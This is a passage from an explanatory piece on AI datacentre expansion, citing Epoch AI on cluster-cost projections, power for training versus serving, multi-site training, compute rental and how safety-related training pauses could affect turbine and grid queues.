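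Epoch AI's own projection is more pessimistic, moving the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It assumes that delays accumulate as companies wait to see the returns on one investment before making the next. Epoch AI also says the effect could be smaller. The record for computing capacity at a single site was still doubling every seven months in June 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared at the largest sites.

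Companies can also spread their computing over several places. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* divides the power used for AI about equally between training, experiments and serving users. Companies can serve users well from many smaller sites, which can use spare local grid capacity. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but Epoch AI has also described how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10 GW training run. Each would need about 830 MW, less than the largest sites have now. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this. Spreading the work makes power easier to find, but the total needed stays about the same.

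A company whose sites are late can rent computers from a competitor. Anthropic has used part of Colossus 2 since June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Renting gives the use of existing computers to whoever values them most, so a delay at one company's site may slow another company's work.

Demand can change for reasons unrelated to construction. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. A pause of a few weeks has little effect on orders for generators that will arrive in 2029, and a company can use the idle chips to serve customers. A much longer pause, or a law that limited training, could lead developers to give up turbine slots and grid requests, which would shorten the queues for others.
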